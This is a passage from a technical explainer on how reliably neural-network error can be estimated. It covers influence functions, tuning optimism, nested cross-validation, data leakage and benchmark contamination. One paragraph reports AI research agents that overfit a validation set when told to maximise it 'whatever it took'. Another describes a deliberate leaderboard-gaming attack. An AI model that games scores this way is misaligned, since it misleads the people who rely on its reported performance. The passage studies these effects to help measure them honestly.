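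The results also have not held up in a broader test. Naganuma and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Nakai and others, which compared more than 40 measures across 10,000 configurations. Measures based on information criteria often had negligible power to predict performance on new data from the same distribution as the training data.

### Are influence functions reliable on deep networks?

Most current work on influence functions is about data attribution, which means finding the training examples responsible for a particular output. Its findings are also relevant to error estimation because both uses rely on the same approximation to retraining.

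According to *IMU* (2025), a paper on removing data from trained models, a large study by Basu and colleagues found that influence-function estimates were brittle and that their accuracy depended on a network's depth, width, architecture and regularisation. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) names two large sources of error. Real networks usually stop training before they reach a minimum, and the approximation describes a model that starts from the final weights instead of from scratch. The paper also cites earlier work showing that influence functions on deep networks approximate the effect of raising the loss on one example while keeping the weights and predictions close to where they were, which differs from leave-one-out.

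Random seeds make even a perfect approximation hard to check. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out that differences between seeds can hide the effect of removing one example. They propose predicting how the removal shifts the whole distribution of trained networks. Seed noise is less of an obstacle for error estimation, since averaging over thousands of left-out examples cancels much of it. Averaging doesn't cancel an error that has the same direction for every example, such as treating a memorised image as if the network would have recognised it without training on it.

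Mlodozeniec and colleagues also discuss unrolled differentiation, which tracks how giving an example less weight affects each step of training. It doesn't require the network to have reached a minimum, and it tends to be more accurate than influence functions, but it requires more computation.

The most careful recent test of influence functions is *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026). They trained GPT-2-type language models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They then removed all sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or were about a certain fact, and retrained to confirm that the model had learned the construction or fact from those sentences. They also checked whether three kinds of influence function ranked the removed sentences highly. On average, the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but many lacked the property in question, and the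 results varied with the method, model size and type of property. Influence functions may be good enough for finding suspicious training data, but estimating leave-one-out error requires knowing how much each example affects its own loss, which Sindlinger and colleagues did not test.

### Estimates made during training

Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, come closer to an error estimate. At any point in training, they approximate removing an example by taking an optimisation step on it in the opposite direction. This changes the prediction for that example by roughly its current error multiplied by the model's uncertainty about it. On CIFAR-10, a leave-one-out score computed this way from the training images alone followed the same trend as the test loss of ResNet-20, a 20-layer network. Such a score could show a developer when overfitting begins. However,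 it could follow the trend of the test loss and still differ from it in value, so it may not estimate the true error accurately.

Litman and Guo apply leave-one-out to a single training step. For each example in a batch, they calculate how much a step based on the other examples would reduce that example's loss. The average of these reductions estimates how fast the true loss is falling, without any validation data. The calculation is accurate for small steps, but it requires batches the network has never trained on, and the ordinary logged loss on such batches is already a held-out measurement.

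In theory, adding up such effects over a whole run recovers the gap between training and true loss. In their experiments, Litman and Guo use only the one-step version, to improve training. Their optimiser skips updating a weight when its gradients conflict too much across the examples in the batch. On a small arithmetic task, this cut the steps needed to reach 95% held-out accuracy from 29,450 to 5,950, but the experiment did not test whether the method can estimate true error.

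### Starting the fold models from the final weights

Starting the fold models from the final model's weights reduces the computation needed for cross-validation, but those weights have already been trained on the left-out data. Suppose a developer has trained the final model for 100 epochs. Instead of training five fold models from scratch, the developer copies the final weights five times and trains each copy for five more epochs without its left-out fold. Including the final model, the total is equivalent to 120 epochs on the full data set instead of 500.

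Such a warm start is harmless for a model with a single best setting of its weights, like ridge regression, because training the fold model leads to the same minimum wherever it begins.

If training for each fold starts from the final weights of an interpolating network, the network already fits all the remaining examples. Under squared loss without weight decay, their gradients are zero, so the weights don't change. Each fold model is therefore identical to the final model, which trained on the left-out fold, and its error on that fold is zero. Cross-validation then gives the same estimate as resubstitution but takes more computation. The same happens with the two-point kernel model, where the left-out residuals are 0 and 0 if training starts from the fitted weights, but 1 and −0.5 if it starts from zero.

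With cross-entropy or weight decay, the weights do move, and the network may gradually forget the left-out images. The estimate then lies between the training error and the real cross-validation error, depending on how long the extra training lasts. How much the network has forgotten can't be determined from the estimate alone.

Machine unlearning methods, which try to remove the effect of chosen examples from a trained network, could in principle solve this, but they would have to remove the effect from every layer. *IMU* avoids a Hessian for the whole network by using an approximation at the final classifier. That may suit its purpose, but it is a problem for error estimation because it would leave the earlier layers unchanged, and those layers contained the memorisation in Feldman and Zhang's experiment.

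Fold models can safely start from any weights that do not depend on their left-out examples, such as weights pretrained on other data. Two fold models can also share the part of training that uses neither of their left-out folds. With four folds, a developer could train one network on the first two, copy it, and continue training one copy on the third fold and the other on the fourth. The developer would then test each copy on the fold it was not trained on, and repeat the process with the pairs swapped to get the other two results. If each stage makes the same number of passes through its new data, this takes a third less computation than four separate runs. The final model would have to be trained in similar stages, or cross-validation would be measuring a different training procedure from the one in use.

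## What does tuning a network do to its validation error?

Developers seldom know in advance which learning rate, augmentation strength or number of epochs will suit their data. They usually try many combinations of such settings, called configurations, measure the error of each on validation data, and keep the one with the lowest error. That lowest error is optimistic, like the lowest error among several epochs, because it is usually low partly by chance.

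Suppose a developer tries 50 configurations that all have a true error of 20%. On 80 validation images, each measured error has a standard error of 4.5 percentage points. The lowest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest measured error would be about 10%. On 400 images, the standard error is 2 points and the lowest measured error would be about 15.5%. If the developer has 400 images in all, a 20% hold-out set would give the 10% figure, and five-fold cross-validation would give a figure close to 15.5% if the covariance between folds were small.

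In practice, the luck of different configurations isn't independent, because the developer normally tests them all on the same images. A blurred image that fools one network will probably fool the others. If the validation set contains unusually many such images, every measured error rises together, which doesn't help any one configuration to win. With e as the common true error, σ as the standard error and ρ as the correlation between two configurations' measured errors,

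$$\mathbb{E}[\text{lowest measured error}] \approx e - c_T\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

The value of c_T grows with the number of configurations T, from 1.54 for 10 to 2.25 for 50. A correlation of 0.75 halves the bias, so the winning configuration would appear to have an error of about 15% on 80 images and 17.8% on 400. The bias is usually smaller still when the configurations' true errors differ, since only those close to the best can win by luck.

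### An experiment on medical images

Buturović (2026), in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, compared three ways of scoring configurations:

- Fixed hold-out uses one random split, with 80% of the images for training and 20% for validation, for every configuration.
- Reshuffled hold-out draws a new 80/20 split for each configuration.
- Five-fold cross-validation scores each configuration by its average over the same five folds.

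The tasks were to detect pneumonia on chest radiographs, to tell malignant or premalignant skin lesions from benign ones, and to sort Tiny ImageNet images into 200 classes. Buturović used ResNet-18 for all three and repeated the radiograph experiment with a vision transformer. Both networks had been pretrained on ImageNet. In each run, a search program tried 50 configurations, or 30 for Tiny ImageNet, using earlier scores to choose what to try next. Buturović then retrained the best-scoring configuration on all n images and tested it on a large separate test set.

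The score was the AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The "gap" in the table is the absolute difference between the winner's validation AUROC and the retrained network's test AUROC. Each figure is an average over 25 paired runs, and a negative change in the gap means cross-validation gave the more accurate estimate.

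| Task and network | n | Change in gap, cross-validation vs fixed hold-out | Change in gap, cross-validation vs reshuffled hold-out | Change in test AUROC, cross-validation vs fixed hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographs, ResNet-18 | 100 | −0.116 | −0.150 | +0.051 |
| | 300 | −0.030 | −0.080 | +0.012 |
| | 1,000 | −0.018 | −0.041 | +0.005 |
| | 3,000 | −0.012 | −0.025 | +0.002 |
| Radiographs, transformer | 100 | −0.109 | −0.130 | +0.058 |
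| | 300 | −0.042 | −0.060 | +0.021 |
| | 1,000 | −0.017 | −0.039 | +0.002 |
| | 3,000 | −0.011 | −0.024 | +0.001 |
| Skin lesions, ResNet-18 | 100 | −0.109 | −0.106 | +0.007 |
| | 300 | −0.041 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| | 1,000 | −0.023 | −0.037 | +0.001 |
| | 3,000 | −0.017 | −0.017 | +0.003 |

Cross-validation had a smaller gap than hold-out in all 24 comparisons. After correction for multiple comparisons, the confidence intervals still excluded zero in all 12 comparisons with reshuffled hold-out and in 8 of the 12 with fixed hold-out.

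Test performance barely changed, except perhaps with 100 radiographs. The transformer's gain there was 0.058, but the interval (−0.021 to +0.138) included zero. ResNet-18's interval excluded zero in the main analysis, but not in a stricter one that treated each sample of images as a single observation. Cross-validation therefore seldom improved the network, and mostly helped by giving the developer a more accurate estimate of its performance.

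On Tiny ImageNet, the gap was negligible under all three methods, and no two methods differed by more than 0.003. The AUROC, averaged over 200 classes, was already high, which left little error to remove. The task was still not easy, as the networks classified only 41% to 62% of the test images correctly.

The gap reflects sampling noise as well as selection optimism. With 100 radiographs, the hold-out set has 20 images, of which four or five show pneumonia. If the true AUROC is 0.8, a standard formula puts the standard error of a score from 5 positive and 15 negative images at about 0.13. Even for a configuration chosen in advance, the score would miss the true value by about 0.10 on average. Averaging over five such folds would reduce this error to about 0.05 if the folds were independent. Sampling noise alone could therefore explain roughly half of the 0.116 improvement.

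The comparison also gave cross-validation five times as much computation as hold-out, with 250 training runs per search instead of 50. Buturović did this deliberately, to see what the extra computation achieves, so the experiment doesn't show how hold-out would do with equal computation. Each result comes from only five samples of images. The radiograph samples came from a pool of 5,336 images, so two samples of 3,000 would share more than half of their images. The results apply to fine-tuning, and Tiny ImageNet is a special case because its photographs come from the collection used for pretraining.

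### A new split for every configuration

Reshuffled hold-out had a larger gap than fixed hold-out in 11 of the 12 medical settings, and Buturović found no reason to use it. But Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, recommend reshuffling to find better configurations.

A fixed split can happen to favour a whole group of similar, mediocre configurations, and the search then picks one of them. Drawing a new split for each configuration makes it less likely that the whole group is favoured, so a configuration near the true best has a better chance of being picked. Nagler and colleagues showed that new splits help when many configurations are almost equally good and the estimates are noisy. They hurt when the best configuration stands out clearly, or when the noise is so strongly correlated across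 configurations that a fixed split ranks them correctly anyway.

Their theory also explains the larger gap. In large samples, reshuffling 20% hold-out sets reduces the correlation ρ to a fifth. In the example with 80 validation images, ρ would fall from 0.75 to 0.15, and the winner's error would appear to be 10.7% instead of 15%. Reshuffling cross-validation folds makes almost no difference, because each configuration is tested on every example either way.

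Nagler and colleagues tested the idea on tabular datasets with 500 to 5,000 examples, using boosted trees, a linear model and a small neural network. When they chose among 500 random configurations by AUROC, reshuffled hold-out gave about the same test performance as five-fold cross-validation, with a fifth as many training runs. When they chose by cross-entropy in small samples, reshuffling usually worsened the results.

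Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured both effects in the same data. For hold-out with AUROC, reshuffling widened the gap between validation and test scores by 0.055 but brought the chosen configuration 0.006 closer to the best one tried. Reshuffling can therefore improve the choice of configuration while making the chosen configuration's validation score a worse estimate of its test score. Buturović's test results are too imprecise to show whether reshuffling also improves the choice for image networks. With ResNet-18 and 100 radiographs, reshuffled hold-out had a test AUROC 0.011 higher than fixed hold-out, with an interval from −0.045 to +0.067.

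### When more tuning makes the choice worse

Schneider and colleagues distinguish an optimistic validation score from a poor choice of configuration. They define overtuning as the true error of the current winner (the configuration with the best validation score so far) minus the lowest true error among all winners so far. Suppose the first configuration has a true error of 20%, a later winner has 16%, and the final winner has 17%. The search has overtuned by 1 point and lost a quarter of the 4 points it had gained. If a search loses more than it gained, the developer would have done better to keep the first configuration.

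They looked for overtuning in seven published collections of tuning runs, leaving out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning hardly improved the test score. Of the remaining runs, about 60% showed no overtuning, and about 10% ended with a configuration worse than the first or default one. Longer searches made overtuning more likely, though the effect levelled off. Larger datasets and cross-validation, especially repeated cross-validation, made overtuning rarer and milder.

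Neural networks were among the models most prone to overtuning on small tabular datasets, but overtuning was minimal in FCNet, LCBench and PD1, three collections of neural-network runs. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) also reports little sign of overtuning in searches of up to 200 steps, where validation and test results improved together.

### Nested cross-validation

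A developer can correct the optimism of the winning score by testing the winner on data that played no part in the search. Nested cross-validation does this without giving up any example permanently. (Bates and colleagues use the same name for their method of setting confidence intervals.) With 1,000 images, 50 configurations and five folds at both levels, the steps are:

1. Set aside one outer fold of 200 images.
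2. Divide the other 800 into five inner folds and score all 50 configurations by cross-validation on them.
3. Retrain the best configuration on all 800 images.
4. Test it once on the outer fold.
5. Repeat for the other four outer folds and average the five test errors.

The five searches may choose different configurations. As in ordinary cross-validation, the average estimates the procedure's error when it is given 800 images, but the procedure now includes the search. To get the final model, the developer runs the search once more on all 1,000 images and retrains the chosen configuration.

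As *RobustModelMaker* (2026) explains, the number of runs in the inner searches is the number of outer folds times the number of inner folds times the number of configurations. Here that is 1,250 runs, each on 640 images. If every run has the same number of epochs, the total computation, including the final search, equals 1,005 training runs on the full dataset. The final search and retraining account for 201 of these. Replacing cross-validation with a single 80/20 split in every search reduces the total to 205, but makes each choice of configuration noisier.

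Pagés Navarrete (2026), in *A CNN search for ultra-short-period planets in TESS*, measured how much nested cross-validation matters for a small network with about 50,000 weights. The network had to tell real planets from false alarms in 364 light curves, which are records of a star's brightness over time. The only setting to choose was the epoch at which to stop training. Choosing it on the test fold gave an average AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.801 when it was chosen on a separate inner validation set. Choosing on the test fold gave the higher score in all five folds. Some of the difference may arise because the nested version trains on less data, since it reserves a fifth of each fitting set for choosing the epoch.

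A bias of 0.04 is as large as many published differences between networks. According to *RobustModelMaker*, earlier work found that the inflation is worst with sample sizes in the low hundreds, and that nested cross-validation removes it but has higher variance.

### Reusing public test sets

Researchers as a group also tune on test data. Thousands of papers have reported results on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, and each new design builds on those that scored well. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) demonstrated the danger with an example in which an analyst uses a hold-out set to pick promising variables and then tests the resulting classifier on the same set. The classifier's score is too high, and cross-validation would not help, because the same data would still be used both to choose the variables and to test the classifier.

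If researchers fix their models in advance, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of models. In the worst case, when each model depends on earlier results, it must grow with the square root of that number. Going from 100 models to 10,000 would then require ten times as many test examples, compared with twice as many if the models were fixed in advance.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked whether this had happened by building new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, far more than chance could explain.

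Overfitting to the old test images would be an obvious explanation. In that case, though, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. Instead they lost the least. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies followed the line

$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.69 \times \text{old accuracy} - 72.7\%$$

so models with 90% and 95% on the old images had about 79% and 88% on the new ones. The slope for ImageNet was 1.11, and the ranking of models hardly changed on either dataset. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images for ImageNet, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly.

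*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) studied 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. A separate test set, used only once, decides the final ranking. The public and final results agreed well, with little sign of substantial overfitting.

One reason is the correlation in the formula above. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points out that models on the same benchmark make similar predictions, so their scores differ less by chance and picking the best one benefits less from luck. Blum and Hardt had suggested another reason in 2015, which is that researchers learn little about the test set if they respond only when a model clearly beats the previous best.

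Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a related explanation, that successful designs are simple enough to describe in a few words. They had AI research agents develop models for eight tasks while checking their scores on a validation set. A second agent then received the training data and a description of at most 32 tokens, and largely matched the first agent's performance. A message that short can't carry much information about particular validation examples. When the researchers instead gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score whatever it took, that score was more than 10% better than the score on separate data in 38 of 102 cases, and the second agent could not reproduce the advantage.

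The most direct measurement comes from *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026). Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 networks on five benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random configurations, then picked the best by validation accuracy and the best by test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, picking by test accuracy raised the reported accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points, and made no difference in almost half the runs. On MRPC, a paraphrase task with about 4,000 examples in all, the gain was 1.0 to 1.6 points.

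When every network was tuned on the test set, the rankings stayed the same apart from two swaps between neighbours with nearly equal scores. Fregonara and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set if they disclose it. But the rankings are reliable only if every network is tuned this way. On MRPC, the language model RoBERTa ranked second to DeBERTa when both were tuned on the test set and when both were tuned on validation data. Yet RoBERTa tuned on the test set scored 87.1%, against 86.2% for DeBERTa tuned on validation data. Even when the ranking is right, a developer who wants to know the true error gets an optimistic estimate. The study covers only single random searches, and Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive searches, or years of reuse by many groups, could do more harm.

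Modern leaderboards may be easier to overfit because they report many scores at once. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, proved that the protection Blum and Hardt described can fail when a model can be "best" in many ways. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks. Each attack made 2,048 to 32,768 submissions that switched at random between two existing models, and used the feedback to build a final entry. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, in 49% of trials the final entry came first on the reused data but not on fresh data. When it revealed the separate task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks, this happened in 95% of trials. These attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

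## When does held-out data mislead too?

Cross-validation can be as optimistic as training error when the held-out examples resemble the training examples more closely than future ones will. The first section treated past and future examples as independent draws from one distribution, but a weaker condition is enough. Let S₋ᵢ be a fold model's training set and zⱼ an example in the left-out fold. Let S′ be a training set of the same size that a developer might have when putting a network to use, and z_new an example that the network then meets. Cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate for that use if

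$$(S_{-i},\, z_j)\ \text{ has the same distribution as }\ (S',\, z_{\text{new}})$$

Each held-out example must relate to the training set in the same way a future example will. Shuffling the data achieves this when the examples are independent and future data come from the same source. Examples in medical data are often not independent, because one patient supplies many of them.

### Many slices from one patient

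Suppose a developer has brain scans of 100 patients, with 20 slices from each, and shuffles the 2,000 slices into five folds. The model tested on each slice has trained on about 15 of the same patient's other 19 slices. Suppose also that a coin flip decided each patient's diagnosis. The true error on new patients is 50%, since nothing in a scan predicts a coin flip. But a network that recognises patients by the shape of their brains can give each left-out slice the diagnosis it learned from that patient's other slices, and its cross-validation error will be close to zero. Keeping all of a patient's slices in one fold raises the estimate to 50% on average.

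In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) gave 200 people random diagnoses and trained three networks on slices of their scans. Held-out accuracy was 94% to 96% when they split the data by slice, and 49% to 53% when they split it by person. The table gives the ResNet-18 results, including the training accuracy under the slice split.

| Data | People | Training accuracy | Test accuracy, split by slice | Test accuracy, split by person |
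|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS, random diagnoses | 200 | 99.1% | 93.7% | 50.8% |
| OASIS, Alzheimer's | 200 | 100% | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| ADNI, Alzheimer's | 200 | 100% | 96.9% | 68.7% |
| PPMI, Parkinson's | 200 | 100% | 96.1% | 48.1% |
| Versilia, Parkinson's | 34 | 95.1% | 92.6% | 51.4% |

Cross-validation by slice came within six points of the training accuracy every time, so it was hardly more informative than resubstitution. For Parkinson's disease, the network did no better than chance on new people, yet splitting by slice made it look nearly perfect. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that their networks overfitted heavily and that better training might have narrowed the gap for the real diagnoses.

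Newer studies differ widely in how much higher accuracy is with a split by slice than with a split by person. On another collection of slices from Alzheimer's research, *3D MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification Using Multi-Modal 3D CNN* (2026) reports 99.2% accuracy with a split by slice and 79.3% with a split by person. In *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, Li and Oluwadare (2026) trained four networks to distinguish three types of brain tumour, using 3,064 slices from 233 patients. They matched the two kinds of split in fold size and class counts. Balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, was only 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points higher with the split by slice.

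The gap is probably smaller because the tumour is visible in the slice, so recognising the patient helps the networks less. But the error was also low even with the split by patient, which limited how large the gap could be. For ResNet-50, the balanced error was 6.1% with the split by patient and 1.8% with the split by slice, so splitting by slice understated the error by about two-thirds. Li and Oluwadare couldn't establish how much of the gap comes from recognising patients and how much from shared anatomy or scanner settings. They kept the test slices fixed and added training slices either from the same patients or from other patients with the same tumour type, but only one of the five planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

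### Brain recordings cut into segments

Electroencephalography (EEG) records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, and researchers usually cut each recording into segments of a few seconds to get more training examples. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, trained a convolutional network to distinguish people with Alzheimer's from people who had memory complaints but no measurable impairment. Its accuracy was 99.8% when segments from the same person could be in both the training and test sets, but 53.0%, indistinguishable from guessing, when each person's segments were all in one set. Of 63 published deep-learning studies they examined, only 17 clearly kept each person's segments together.

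The gap was smaller for detecting epileptic seizures, at 79.1% when the data were split by segment and 65.1% when they were split by person. Each patient's recording contains segments with and without a seizure, so recognising the patient isn't enough to determine the label. *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* (Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern across more than 100,000 trained networks. Splitting by segment inflated accuracy greatly for Parkinson's and Alzheimer's, but much less for identifying which fist a person was moving or imagining moving.

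Even with a model pretrained on a large collection of EEG, held-out accuracy can be inflated when segments from the same person are in both the training and test sets. In *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection*, Racz and Csukly (2026) used a pretrained model to turn each segment into a list of features, then trained a linear classifier to detect schizophrenia. When they split the data by person instead of by segment, accuracy on three datasets fell from 96.4% to 83.5%, from 98.3% to 73.1% and from 88.8% to 59.4%. They also screened 95 published papers, and the median best reported accuracy was 97% where they identified leakage and 86% where they found none.

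Splitting by person also shows how few independent examples there are. If a network gets all 20 slices of a patient right or all of them wrong, 2,000 slices from 100 patients give no more information about its error than one slice from each patient would. At a true error of 20%, the standard error is then 4 percentage points, instead of the 0.9 expected from 2,000 independent slices. *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (Aggul, 2026) used 15,014 segments from 121 children, some with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The best network's balanced accuracy was 73.4%, with a 95% interval from 65.6% to 80.4%.

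Agreement between folds is no evidence against this kind of leakage. *BrainFusionNet*, a 2026 paper on detecting brain tumours, reports a five-fold accuracy of 98.9% with a spread of 0.2 points, on public images that have no patient identifiers. If slices from the same patients appear in all five folds, accuracy is inflated by about the same amount in each fold, so the results agree.

Splitting by segment is sometimes appropriate. *The AHEPA EEG benchmark*, a review of dementia research, describes it as appropriate for studying how consistent a classifier is within one person. It can also suit a headset that its owner calibrates before use, since the classifier will have trained on that person's recordings. Even then, the developer should test on a later session, because neighbouring segments from one session are more alike than recordings made on different days.

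### Copies in the test set

Duplicates are an extreme form of grouped data. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched the CIFAR test sets for images with a near-copy in the training set, such as the same photograph with shifted colours. They found 286 among the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and 891 among those of CIFAR-100. If p is the share of duplicates, the measured error is

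$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}} = p\,\mathrm{Err}_{\text{dup}} + (1-p)\,\mathrm{Err}_{\text{rest}}$$

On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer ResNet had an error of 26.1% on the whole test set but only 2.9% on the duplicates, so the formula gives about 28.4% for the rest. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images, the error was 29.2%, perhaps because the new images were a little harder than average. Across six networks, replacing the duplicates raised the error by an average of 2.7 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 0.4 on CIFAR-10, and only two networks changed places in either ranking.

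Recht and colleagues used a looser definition and counted about 800 near-duplicates in the CIFAR-10 test set. Most networks classified 99% to 100% of these correctly. Removing them would lower the accuracy of a network that scored 90% overall to 89.1%, so duplicates explain only about one point of the 3 to 15 point drop that Recht and colleagues measured on their new test images.

Removing duplicates also doesn't always lower a misleading score. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, found that 460 of the 1,600 test images in a widely used public collection of brain scans had a near-copy in the training set. When they removed those images, the accuracy of the nine networks they had trained rose by 0.9 points on average, and by less than 0.3 points for most of the better networks, though they had expected it to fall. They suggest that 12 epochs of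 training with strong augmentation may be too few for the networks to memorise individual images, or that the duplicates may be harder than the other images.

The remaining test images were not independent of the training set. Vangala and colleagues could trace 201 test images to a patient, and 192 of those had another slice from the same patient in training. The tumour-free scans also came from a different source than the tumour scans. A simple classifier that used only file properties, such as image dimensions and file size, distinguished the two classes with 95.9% balanced accuracy. The networks were not given those properties, but scans from different sources may also differ in brightness, framing or sharpness, and a network can use those differences.

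Whether a test set should include duplicates of training examples depends on how the model will be used. A spam filter will keep receiving copies of messages it trained on, so a test set without any would underestimate its accuracy.

### Preparing the data before splitting it

A developer can split the data correctly and still let the left-out examples influence training through an earlier step. Rotating or cropping images before the split puts versions of the same photograph on both sides. Another common mistake is using the whole dataset to choose features by how well they match the labels. Racz and Csukly tested this with one list of EEG features per person and a classifier that used only ten of them. Including the left-out person's data when choosing the features raised the leave-one-person-out accuracy by 8.7 points on average. The effect was negligible in a different pipeline that kept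 half of all the features, where the selection had less opportunity to fit the left-out labels.

Moscovich (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, showed that preprocessing can bias cross-validation in either direction even if it ignores the labels. Examples include rescaling features and keeping only those that vary most. The bias is most worrying when there are few examples and many features. It should be tiny when normalising the colours of 50,000 photographs, because each image barely affects the average. The remedy in all these cases is to repeat the step inside every fold, using only the training examples, and then apply the result to the left-out ones.

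Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort such mistakes into eight types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | Reporting the training error |
| Preprocessing on all the data | Copying examples of a rare class before the split |
| Feature selection on all the data | Choosing genes by their link to the disease before the split |
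| Duplicates | The same image in training and test sets |
| Illegitimate features | Predicting high blood pressure from the use of drugs that treat it |
| Temporal leakage | Testing on data older than the training data |
| Dependent examples | Slices from one patient on both sides |
| Biased test sample | Leaving out borderline cases of autism |

Their use of "leakage" is broader than usual because it includes biased test samples, which can mislead even when no information about them reaches training. The first type in the table is resubstitution, which is still in use. In one review of research on family relations, none of the 15 papers examined had a separate test set.

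The 2023 paper counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. The running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by its last update in May 2024. These totals come from 41 papers written to document errors, so they don't show what share of all research is affected.

### Test questions in the pretraining data

A foundation model is a large network that one organisation pretrains on broad data and others adapt. If a test question and its answer were in the pretraining data, the test score partly measures performance on training data. Splitting the fine-tuning data cannot fix this, because every fold model starts from weights already trained on all the folds, as with the warm-started fold models described earlier.

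Experiments that deliberately add test questions to the training data show that the effect of contamination depends on the number of copies and on what happens afterwards. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) put copies of MATH, a set of competition problems, into the pretraining text. According to its fitted scaling curves, a single copy gave a lower loss on those problems than unlimited training on clean text would. Tests on modified problems indicated that the gain came from memorisation.

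Accuracy inflated by test questions in the training data can fall back to normal as training continues. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) added five copies of a set of school mathematics problems early in a training run. Accuracy on them jumped, then returned to the level of a model trained without them. Later training on instructions or with rewards could reopen the gap, by up to 4% for the smallest model. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also found that models partly forget test questions, but when the questions had been repeated 144 times, the effect was still detectable at the end of training.

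Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data of public models, so they look for signs that a model has memorised test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models a few examples from each of 20 benchmarks and let them continue the text. Some of the models wrote out other complete test questions with their answers. The paper proposes recomputing scores with every leaked question counted as wrong. This is deliberately harsh, because a model might have solved some of those questions even if they had not been in its training data.

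*BenchChecker* (2026) instead removes the questions it classes as contaminated from benchmarks in which models repair real software bugs. Among the ten best entries on each leaderboard, the success rate fell by up to 11.8% of its original value on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench. On SWE-bench Verified, the fall exceeded 20% for bugs that take a person one to four hours to fix, but was below 10% for quicker ones. The paper attributes this to memorisation of difficult bugs. However, the remaining bugs may also be harder, because bugs from famous projects may be both more widely discussed online and easier for other reasons. Most of the SWE-bench Verified entries used Claude 4 models, which newer ones have since replaced.

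Flaws in a benchmark can also make a score too low. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) recounts OpenAI's audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had failed. Faulty tests had caused 59.4% of the failures, and OpenAI recommended that developers stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

Newly written questions help to check for memorisation, since no model can have trained on them before they existed. Suppose a model scores 90% on an old test and 80% on a new one. The new test may simply be harder, so the developer also needs a model that never had access to the old questions. If that model scores 75% on the old test and 70% on the new one, difficulty accounts for about five of the first model's ten-point drop and memorisation for the other five. This calculation assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores equally, which wasn't true of the image classifiers that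 Recht and colleagues tested. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) also points out that new text isn't necessarily free of contamination, and a page published yesterday may repeat a question from years ago.

Estimates of contamination disagree partly because they measure different things. Searching for exact copies misses paraphrases, translations and discussions of a question, all of which *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts as contamination. Tests of recall miss questions that improved a model's answers but that it cannot repeat. Neither method measures how much contamination raised a score, since a model may have forgotten a question or been able to solve it anyway.

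*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) tried to measure directly how contamination affects scores. It calibrated its method on 74 models, most of them fine-tuned on known test questions, and then applied it to 47 public ones. Contamination raised most models' scores by similar amounts, so rankings seldom changed. Someone choosing between models can therefore still mostly rely on the rankings, but the error measured on each benchmark is too low.

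### A new hospital or a new year

Even a perfectly separated test set describes only the distribution it came from. Suppose a network has a true error of 10% at the hospital that supplied its data and 20% at the next one. The error of a cross-validation estimate at the new hospital then has two parts:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_{\text{CV}} - \mathrm{Err}_{\text{new}} = \big(\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_{\text{CV}} - \mathrm{Err}_{\text{old}}\big) + \big(\mathrm{Err}_{\text{old}} - \mathrm{Err}_{\text{new}}\big)$$

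More folds and more data from the old hospital can shrink the first part, but the second stays at −10 points. Training error has the same problem in addition to its usual optimistic bias.

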